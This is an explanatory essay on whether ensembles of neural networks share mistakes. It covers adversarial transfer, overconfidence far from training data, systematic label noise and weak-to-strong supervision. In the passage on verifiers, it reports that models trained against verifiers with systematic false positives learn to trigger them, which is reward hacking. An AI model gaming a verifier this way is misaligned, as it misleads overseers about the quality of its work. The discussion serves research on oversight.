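Among the images that fooled both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the share that both networks misclassified in the same way rose from 63% to 80%. The second attack fooled ResNet-18 less often, presumably because it could no longer rely on that network's own quirks.

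One image can also contain patterns for two classes. Waseda and colleagues altered single images to make two networks give different wrong labels, both chosen in advance, and succeeded on over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling test with each of the two labels. Of the 20 networks they trained this way, 19 scored between 24% and 83% on ordinary images, and one scored 10.2%, about the same as guessing. Networks that rely on the two patterns to different degrees would make different mistakes. An attacker could use the same method to make networks disagree, for example to overwhelm the people who review flagged inputs.

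These experiments used image classifiers built between 2014 and 2023, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Language models also read text, which can't be changed invisibly the way a pixel can. The reasoning about attackers depends less on the type of model. Models that rely on the same patterns can fail on the same altered input, and an attacker who can test an alteration on every member can look for one that fools them all. Training a system to score well with a panel of reward models involves a similar search without an attacker, as a later section describes.

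### Training members to have different weak points

If same mistakes come from shared patterns, members that rely on different patterns should disagree on an altered input. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposes training for this directly. Its loss is

J = Jₑ + λJₐ,

where Jₑ is the usual loss on ordinary images and Jₐ is the members' average agreement on images with random changes. The number λ sets how much agreement counts. To measure agreement between two members, the method multiplies the probabilities they give to each class and adds up the products. Two members that both give one class 90% and another 10% score 0.82, and if they favour opposite classes, they score 0.18.

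The paper acknowledges that this also penalizes members for agreeing on the right answer. Another problem is that random changes are very different from an attacker's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit networks on randomly perturbed images, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of adversarial examples, about as many as the network without such training. Members that disagree on randomly changed inputs may therefore still agree on deliberately changed ones.

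Such a defence needs an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows every member and designs the attack around them. Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary ensemble of four networks this way, and at least 59% of the images in their most successful attack produced unanimous errors. Researchers have also tested combinations of methods designed to resist attacks, and Warren He and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of their 2017 paper, "Ensembles of weak defenses are not strong".

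If two models have different weak points, an attack on one may not fool the other, but an attacker can still combine two attacks to fool both. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple case in which two models read separate parts of the input, so an attack on one part leaves the other model unaffected. They also trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s after adding a pattern to two central pixels that only the quadratic model could use. Over 60% of attacks had transferred between the models without the pattern, but with it, an attack on either model no longer fooled the other. An attacker could still fool both models by combining the two alterations, and they then gave the same wrong answer.

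Suppose each of k members has a direction in which an alteration of size s fools it, and these directions are at right angles to one another. If the alterations don't interfere with one another, adding them together fools all k members. By Pythagoras's theorem, the combined alteration has size s√k, so the alteration that fools five members needs to be only about 2.2 times as large as one that fools a single member.

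Training on adversarial examples makes each member harder to fool. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, it lowered a digit network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Images altered to fool the original network still fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, and when the retrained network was wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%. Tramèr and colleagues found that similar training widened the gap between two networks' decision boundaries only from 0.32 to 0.63, too little to stop attacks of size 5.

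A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) studies ensembles that decline to answer unless all members agree. With ten networks, it proved that 85.6% of test images could not be altered within a set size limit to fool the ensemble, compared with 85.3% with five. The proof doesn't cover larger alterations or the remaining 14.4% of images. The ten-network ensemble also declined to answer on 97 unaltered images, nearly a tenth of them, because its members disagreed. All ten agreed on a label other than the given one for only one unaltered image, an error rate of 0.1%.

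## What do ensemble members do on inputs far from their training data?

An input can be unfamiliar even when no attacker designed it, as when a digit classifier is shown a letter. Ensembles seem well suited to detecting such inputs. Every member has to fit the same training data, but training doesn't determine its answers elsewhere, so we might expect members to agree near the data and disagree far from it.

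Far from their training data, ensemble members disagree only if chance determines how each one extrapolates. Much of the extrapolation depends on the network's design and on trends in the data, which the members share. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) trained networks to predict how energy varies with a distance, using only data between 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres. Outside that range, their predictions deviated from the true curve in very similar ways.

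### Why ReLU networks become certain

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a classifier becomes certain of one class as an input moves away in almost any direction:

1. Each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network's score for each class is a linear function of the input.
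2. These patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. A ray from the origin must therefore end up in a single region and stay there.
3. In that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate along the ray. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance.
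4. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gaps between scores. As the gaps grow, the winning class's probability tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same rates for every input value. Hein and colleagues consider this almost certain in a normally trained network.

For example, suppose every training input x is a number between 0 and 4, with class B below 2 and class A above it. Two ensemble members fit the data. One gives class A the score x − 2, and the other gives it 2(x − 2). A score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for class A.

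| Input x | Scores | Probability of A, first member | Probability of A, second member | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 4 (edge of the data) | 2 and 4 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 7 | 5 and 10 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 10 and 20 | 99.995% | above 99.9999% | 0.005 |

As inputs get farther from the training data, the members' scores move apart while their probabilities converge. If the right answer at 12 is B, all the members give the same wrong answer, and their probabilities differ less than they do on an ordinary input at 3.

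Both slopes are positive because the training data have class A at the upper end. Now add a second input value that was zero in every training example. Training never changes the weight on that value, so the weight keeps its random starting value, which is positive in about half of the members. Far out in that direction, each member becomes certain of a class chosen by chance, and five members all choose the same one only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Members therefore tend to diverge in directions that the data leave open. Where the data contain a trend, they continue it together, whether or not the trend holds. (Many training recipes also shrink unused weights toward zero, and then the second value has hardly any effect on any member.)

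*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the proof to ensembles. As one input value grows without limit, the variance between members, the entropy of their average and their mutual information all approach fixed values. If each member ends up certain of one class, the mutual information approaches the entropy of the vote, which is zero if all five members choose the same class and 0.97 bits if they split three to two. On a toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty, though these were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

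Even an ensemble with infinitely many members may be overconfident far from its training data. A Bayesian neural network is a kind of infinite ensemble, because it spreads probability over all settings of its weights. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) explains that the variance of the network's output scores grows with the square of the distance from the data. Their standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to the distance, as the scores themselves do, so confidence can stay high. Adding infinitely many ReLU features makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the scores, and far from the data the network is as unsure as it can be.

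### Unfamiliar but not extreme

The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until networks trained on four image datasets were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. When they moved the scaled pixel values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

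The digit network's average confidence was 99% on digits, but only 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on unscaled noise images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found more generally that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts toward one constant, close to the best answer it could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that constant is the share of each class among the training labels, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

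Kang and colleagues observed this drift on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions and two kinds of network. They attribute it to shrinking features. A trained layer responds strongly to the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, so the layer responds more weakly, and the effect builds up through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the features near the end of the network to zero, the remaining output closely matched the best constant answer.

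This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' findings because the two groups studied different kinds of unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues used rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, whose pixel values are no larger than usual. The drift is only a tendency. It didn't hold for adversarial examples, for instance, and the researchers can't yet predict when it will.

Members trained on the same labels have the same best constant answer, so if they all revert to it, their disagreement disappears. The highest averaged probability may still be low enough to serve as a warning, depending on how common each class was in training.

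| How members behave far from the data | Their answers | Disagreement | Highest averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth, slopes with the same sign | all certain of one class | none | near 100% |
| Linear growth, signs set by chance | three certain of A, two of B | high | 60% |
| Reversion, ten equally common classes | all give each class 10% | none | 10% |
| Reversion, one class has 95% of the training labels | all give that class 95% | none | 95% |

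As an example of the last row, a classifier for skin photographs might have a training set that was 95% harmless moles. If all members revert to the constant prediction on pictures from an unfamiliar camera, they will all classify a melanoma as harmless with 95% confidence.

Designers can choose a loss for which the constant answer is cautious. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network predicted the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to predicting average rewards declines to answer. As inputs became less familiar, these networks declined more often, while standard classifiers almost never did. Members of an ensemble of such networks would also agree with each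 other on unfamiliar inputs, but they would agree on declining to answer.

### Spread that falls as errors grow

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, measured both error and disagreement at increasing distances from the training data. They trained networks on several forms of carbon to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which quantum-mechanical calculations give accurately but slowly. They built ensembles of 100 members in four ways: resampling the data, switching off random units, varying the starting weights, and saving snapshots of one training run. They then simulated compressing and stretching the crystals and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical reference values.

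In all four ensembles, the spread between members rose modestly as the crystals left the range of the training data, but more slowly than the error. The spread then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the reference energies were more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's average. The networks also predicted that diamond's energy would flatten out under stretching, when it actually rises.

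These networks didn't use ReLU units, so the proof above doesn't apply to them. Their units have bounded outputs, which might have levelled off far from the data and hidden the differences between members. But the units were also at their limits on familiar crystals, so Kurniawan and colleagues doubt that levelling off fully explains the fall in spread. SchNet, a network with a different design, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off. They conclude that disagreement can be a sign that a model has begun to extrapolate, but doesn't reliably show how far it is extrapolating.

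Varying the members' design can help. In the 2021 energy example, randomly giving each unit one of several activation functions made the members' predictions differ widely outside the range of the data.

### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse (epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge). He first demonstrated it with ensembles whose members are ensembles. If each group averages M independently trained networks, the variance between groups is one M-th of the variance between single networks, so large groups barely disagree. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve and tested them on SVHN. The larger the groups, the smaller the mutual information between them, and the less well it distinguished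 the two datasets.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group because its layers average over many units. Similarly, in theory, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their random start, under certain conditions on the starting weights and the learning rate. In Kirsch's tests on handwritten digits, widening the networks lowered mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. He acknowledges that the link between wide networks and such groups is a hypothesis. As evidence for it, he extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide one, and their disagreement was close to that of a trained ensemble.

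Detection doesn't always get worse when ensemble members disagree less. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it depends only on the ranking. In the digit tests, AUROC rose slightly as the networks got wider. Suppose the disagreement score is 0.01 on familiar inputs and 0.20 on unfamiliar ones for small networks, and 0.002 and 0.04 for large networks. The ranking is the same, but a threshold of 0.10 chosen for the small networks would flag nothing for the large ones. Kirsch also cites *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), in which detection became much worse for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

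*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a simplified model of a large network, in which only the last layer learns and there are more features than training examples. An infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members equals the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. Low disagreement therefore means that a wider network would give about the same answer, which may still be wrong.

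### The case for ensembles as detectors

Disagreement does tend to rise when the data change. The 50 ResNet-50 networks described earlier disagreed about three times as often on photographs of objects in unusual settings as on ordinary ImageNet images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods of predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels. Agreement between models had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The correlations were high even though the models were not calibrated on either dataset, and Jiang and colleagues' explanation of why disagreement matches error requires calibration.

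*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) found that methods using only one network don't consistently outperform ensembles.

However, those correlations describe whole datasets, not single answers. Ensembles also do not always add much. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles of five networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph estimated uncertainty little better than a single network, both on familiar data and on parts of the graph with an unfamiliar structure. Disagreement among members is a reasonable warning that the data has changed, but a lack of disagreement is weak evidence that an input is familiar.

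### Measuring distance directly

A distance-aware method raises uncertainty as an input moves away from the training data, whatever the members answer. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) formally defines this as uncertainty that increases with distance to the nearest training point or a stored reference point. Because checking every possible input is impractical, the paper samples test inputs and directions and measures how often uncertainty rises away from the nearest reference point. Disagreement in the two-member example would fail this test because it falls steadily beyond the edge of the data.

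Hein and colleagues prove that an older design, the radial basis function network, has no such trouble. Its score for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σ aₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the sum runs over the training points xₗ, the numbers aₖₗ are learned and γ sets how quickly a point's influence fades. Far from every training point, all the scores approach zero, so the K classes get nearly equal probabilities. Each probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

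r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(a / ln(1 + Kε)),

where a is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients. With ten classes, γ = 1 and a = 10, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.2.

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how similar they are, because shifting a picture by a few pixels changes many of its values. Most methods therefore measure distance between the features that a trained network computes. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a paper on devices that read brain signals, describes several of these methods. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification compares an input's features with a central point for each class. The deep nearest-neighbour method stores the features of the training inputs and measures a new input's distance to the nearest ones. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty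 fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and treats inputs in areas of low density as unfamiliar, which works only if the classes roughly have that shape.

The features can fail too, because a network may map an unfamiliar input to the same place as a familiar one. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) counters this with a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs. In a test of telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the method scored 90.6 out of 100, compared with 81.0 for a standard network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) also notes that only the atoms around a defect in a simulated material may be unfamiliar, so the average distance over the whole material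 could look normal.

Training a network to be unsure on artificial unfamiliar inputs is a partial substitute. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign every class equal probability on noise images, including ones altered to raise its confidence. Its average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 images it stayed at 76%. Scaling up noise images by a median factor of 45 still made it 99.9% confident.

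Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would flag only unfamiliar inputs. An adversarial example lies very close to a familiar image, and a digit with a misleading colour may resemble many training images. Distance also doesn't help when the nearby training examples have the wrong labels.

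## What happens when all members learn from the same wrong labels?

Wrong labels can make every member of an ensemble wrong on inputs that closely resemble the training data. It depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. A doctor labelling photographs of moles may click the wrong button now and then. Those mistakes are scattered at random, and a model that learns the pattern in the other labels will contradict them. But if the doctor believes that a certain harmless kind of mole is cancerous, every mole of that kind gets the same wrong label, and all the members learn to classify those moles as cancerous.

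A label error is random if it is equally likely on every input with the same true label. It is systematic if its probability depends on some property of the input that a model could learn to detect.

### Two ways to get a fifth of the labels wrong

Suppose two doctors each label a very large set of mole photographs as harmless or cancerous, and each gets 20% of the labels wrong. The first doctor's errors are random. The second doctor mislabels every mole of one recognisable kind, which makes up 20% of the photographs, and gets all the others right. Suppose we then train an ensemble on each set, and its members learn the pattern in the labels without memorising individual photographs. The two ensembles would end up as follows.

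| | First doctor (random errors) | Second doctor (one kind of mole) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probability each member gives its answer | 80% | near 100% |
| Agreement with the doctor on new photographs | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement between members | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 0% | 20%, all unanimous |

The second ensemble looks better on every measure available to someone who has only the doctor's labels. It has lower loss and higher confidence, and it gets a perfect score on new photographs labelled by the same doctor, but its shared-error floor is 20%.

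More data helps only against the first doctor's errors. A model might classify a new mole by majority vote among the n training photographs most like it. With the first doctor's labels, it is wrong 20% of the time for n = 1, 5.8% for n = 5 and 0.04% for n = 25. With the second doctor's labels, it is wrong every time on the kind of mole that doctor mislabels, whatever n is, because all n neighbours have the wrong label.

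Random errors do even less harm when there are many classes. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the right class still has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has about 9%. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites earlier work showing that large networks can generalise even when wrong labels outnumber correct ones, though they need more data.

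Researchers usually test two artificial kinds of label error, which *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) defines. Symmetric noise changes a random fraction of labels to any other class with equal probability. Asymmetric noise also picks examples at random but always makes the same substitution, such as "dog" for "cat", and the paper describes it as much harder to handle. With ten classes, the right label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong under symmetric noise, but only until half are wrong under asymmetric noise.

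Systematic errors can do damage even when they affect only part of a group. Oyen (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, finds that classifiers often cope well with errors spread uniformly over the inputs, but even a few errors can sharply reduce accuracy if they are concentrated where they can move the boundary between classes. Recent methods for training on noisy labels also lost accuracy when the errors depended on the input.

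### When members memorise their labels

Large networks can fit arbitrary labels, so members that train for long enough may memorise the first doctor's random mistakes too. If they all train on the same photographs, they memorise the same mistakes and agree on them. Training each member on different data prevents this agreement, because it comes only from the shared examples.

Bagging draws a separate sample for each member, and any given photograph is missing from about 37% of the samples. If each member repeats every label it has seen and otherwise follows the general pattern, all five members repeat a random error only when all five samples contain the mislabeled photograph, which happens about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). In the other 90%, at least one member gives the right answer, and the disagreement marks the label as suspect.

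This test can't find the second doctor's errors. A member that wasn't trained on a particular mole was still trained on many others of the same kind, all with the same wrong label, so it gives the wrong answer.

*Using Under-trained Deep Ensembles to Learn Under Extreme Label Noise* (2020) has a similar limit. Its method combines briefly trained networks, replaces the training labels with the ensemble's answers, and trains a new model on the relabeled data. The paper leaves consistent errors caused by an annotator's wrong beliefs to future work.

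### Equal accuracy, unequal damage

Experiments on single models confirm that the pattern of errors matters, not just their number. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits, then trained on its own answers to longer problems, one extra digit at a time. In the round that trained on 19-digit problems, the model tolerated random wrong answers in up to 80% of the data. Training on the model's own answers gave worse results than training on randomly corrupted answers of comparable accuracy.

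Reinforcement learning allows a more controlled comparison. A verifier, often a program, checks each of the model's answers and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), ρ⁺ is the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. If its errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The gap between them is

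J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

When both of the verifier's error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so training still pushes the model toward right answers, though only at 60% of full strength. But if the verifier's errors depend on something the model controls, such as a keyword or format, the model can learn to trigger them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the verifier while training two language models. Random errors slowed training but led to similar final performance. Systematic false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers written in English, had the same effect, presumably because the model could still earn rewards with other correct answers. Systematic false positives, such as rewarding any answer that contained a certain keyword, made performance level off or collapse, depending on what triggered them. If several ensemble members trained separately against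 a verifier with such false positives, each could learn to exploit the same error.

Even errors that coincide can average out if they change over time. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trains models to write code, one test could give the same wrong verdict on a whole group of attempts. But the experiment drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so it doesn't cover a verifier that keeps making the same errors.

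### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Random flips and keywords are artificial, whereas weak-to-strong training uses a real model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because people may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a small model stands in for the people.

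1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then let it answer a separate set of questions. Its answers, including its mistakes, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, as an estimate of the best result the student could reach.

They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

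(student − supervisor) / (best result − supervisor).

In one test, an older image network, AlexNet, correctly labeled 56.6% of ImageNet photographs. A student model that copied AlexNet perfectly would have scored the same, but the student trained on its labels reached 64.2%. The same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and that score, or 41.5% of the gap.

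The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, converted to two-way choices | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
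| Reward models, which predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, although their training labels were no better than the supervisors' own answers. They did worst on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots to follow human preferences.

### How often the student copies a mistake

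Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For instance, if a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must repeat at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 wrong answers.

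Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained only to fit the weak labels would copy its supervisor perfectly if it had unlimited data.

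Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to do so. This may be because a small model's mistakes are too irregular for a large model to learn easily, so Burns and colleagues also tested mistakes that the student could easily reproduce. They extracted features of science questions from a language model and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle imitate the supervisor exactly.

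| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | hardly better than the supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than it was right |
| Correct labels, flipped at random until they were as accurate as the supervisor | much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's answers with random flips added | about as accurate as the supervisor without the flips |

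In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The researchers then flipped labels in different patterns on the language datasets, always matching the weak model's error rate. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student learned these errors much faster than it learned a real supervisor's errors. With random flips, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

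In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, and the average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The students in the main experiments may therefore have done well partly because they were bad at predicting their supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that a far more capable model might be very good at predicting human supervisors, which a later section discusses.

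### Why students of one supervisor share its mistakes

Five student models trained on one supervisor's labels learn from the same wrong answers. The function that best fits those labels is the supervisor's own, whatever the random seed. If each student learned it exactly, the five would agree on every question and share all of the supervisor's errors, so combining their answers couldn't remove those errors. Giving each student different questions wouldn't help much, because the same supervisor would make the same kinds of errors in labeling them.

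Students deviate from their supervisor when another influence outweighs the labels. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, explains this in terms of prior beliefs. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true one, but pretraining has made the true rule more natural to the student, so a limited amount of data may not change the student's answer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier theories rely on: the student can represent more than its supervisor, stronger constraints limit how closely it fits the labels, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image network learning from a simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make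 it worse.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the student's prior knowledge matters in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language datasets, for 180 runs. Before training, they measured how similar the two models' answers were, using a metric that the next section describes. Students gained more from training when their answers differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

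Much of that correlation reflects the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. After controlling for this gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that the difference causes the gain, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

| | Average accuracy |
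|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The supervisors started out more accurate because they had already been fine-tuned on each task. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. The student also learned some correct answers from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time.

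These figures compare each student with its supervisor, not with other students, but they limit how often two students would make the same mistake. If two students differ only by chance, both repeat the supervisor's mistake on between 7.9% and 28.1% of those questions. The lower figure comes from the squaring argument in the third section (0.281²) and would require the students to copy at random, with every mistake equally likely to be repeated. The true figure is probably well above 7.9%, since the students would share a pretrained model and some mistakes are easier to copy than others.

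Pretraining therefore makes students differ from their supervisor, but not much from one another. Students that start from the same pretrained model will tend to be alike in which of the supervisor's mistakes they correct and which they copy. Members are more likely to disagree about a copied mistake if they come from different pretraining runs, since one may have learned the right answer there, or if their supervisors tend to make different mistakes.

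Disagreement between the student and the supervisor is also somewhat informative. For tasks with numerical outputs, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. That result is about average performance, so it doesn't show which of the two is right on a particular question.

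### Discounting doubtful labels

Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement on language tasks by adding a loss term that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

According to EleutherAI's formula, the term amounts to replacing each weak label with an average of that label and the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a probability of 70%, and the average weights both equally. The training target for A falls to 35% if the student favours B, which lets the student overrule its supervisor, and rises to 85% if the student also favours A. When both are wrong in the same way, the method makes the student more certain of the mistake.

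EleutherAI repeated the experiment with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a measurable gap. Training with the confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Other changes did no better than ordinary training. These included dropping the 10% of labels that conflicted most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal features, and replacing the weak labels with that classifier's answers. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out most of the knowledge in a student of this size.

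A newer result suggests that students can recover more of the gap, at least on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods, using a slightly smaller student, Qwen3-4B. The student had to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues' students had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents reached 97% after another five days.

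Several of the methods they found compare the weak labels with the strong model's own judgments. One, which recovered 93%, finds a direction inside the strong model that separates true from false statements, without using any labels. It gives a training example a high weight if this direction agrees with the weak label, and almost none if they conflict. Another, which recovered 78%, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and uses the strong model's own prediction where the supervisor is unreliable. These methods can remove errors that only the supervisor makes, but when the strong model makes the same error, they treat the wrong label as trustworthy.

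Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best made coding worse. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the strong model's weak initial judgment of code. A method that used this approach on Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale improved the score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the correct labels. Those labels never entered the training data, but they helped the agents choose among methods, which wouldn't be possible on a task that nobody can grade.

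When the data change, confidently wrong labels can also destabilise the student's training entirely, according to earlier evidence cited in *Trust Functions* (2026), which trains a model to recognise when the weak supervisor is reliable. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors that have learned a misleading feature from biased data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about after the first round. This should help if the student's confidence comes from the reliable feature, but not if the student has learned the misleading one too.

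### Adding more supervisors

Using several supervisors with different habits might cancel out the habits of any one. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models and combines their outputs token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) to produce better labels for one strong student. It reports significant improvements on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Other methods keep only the labels that look reliable. *DC-W2S* (2026), for example, selects a high-value subset of noisy labels to train a model that scores steps in biological reasoning.

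A simple filter would keep only the labels on which all supervisors agree. Take the common-cause committee from the third section, whose members are each wrong 20% of the time and, because of a shared influence, all wrong together in 6% of cases. The filter then has these effects:

| Supervisors | Labels kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 66% | 10% |
| 10 | 38% | 16% |
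| 100 | 30% | 20% |

With three supervisors, the filter halves the error rate. With a hundred, it is no better than a single supervisor, because a hundred supervisors almost never all agree unless the shared influence decides their answer. The remaining errors are also the systematic ones, which a student is most likely to learn. Taking the majority's answer instead would keep every label and reduce the error rate to about 6% at best.

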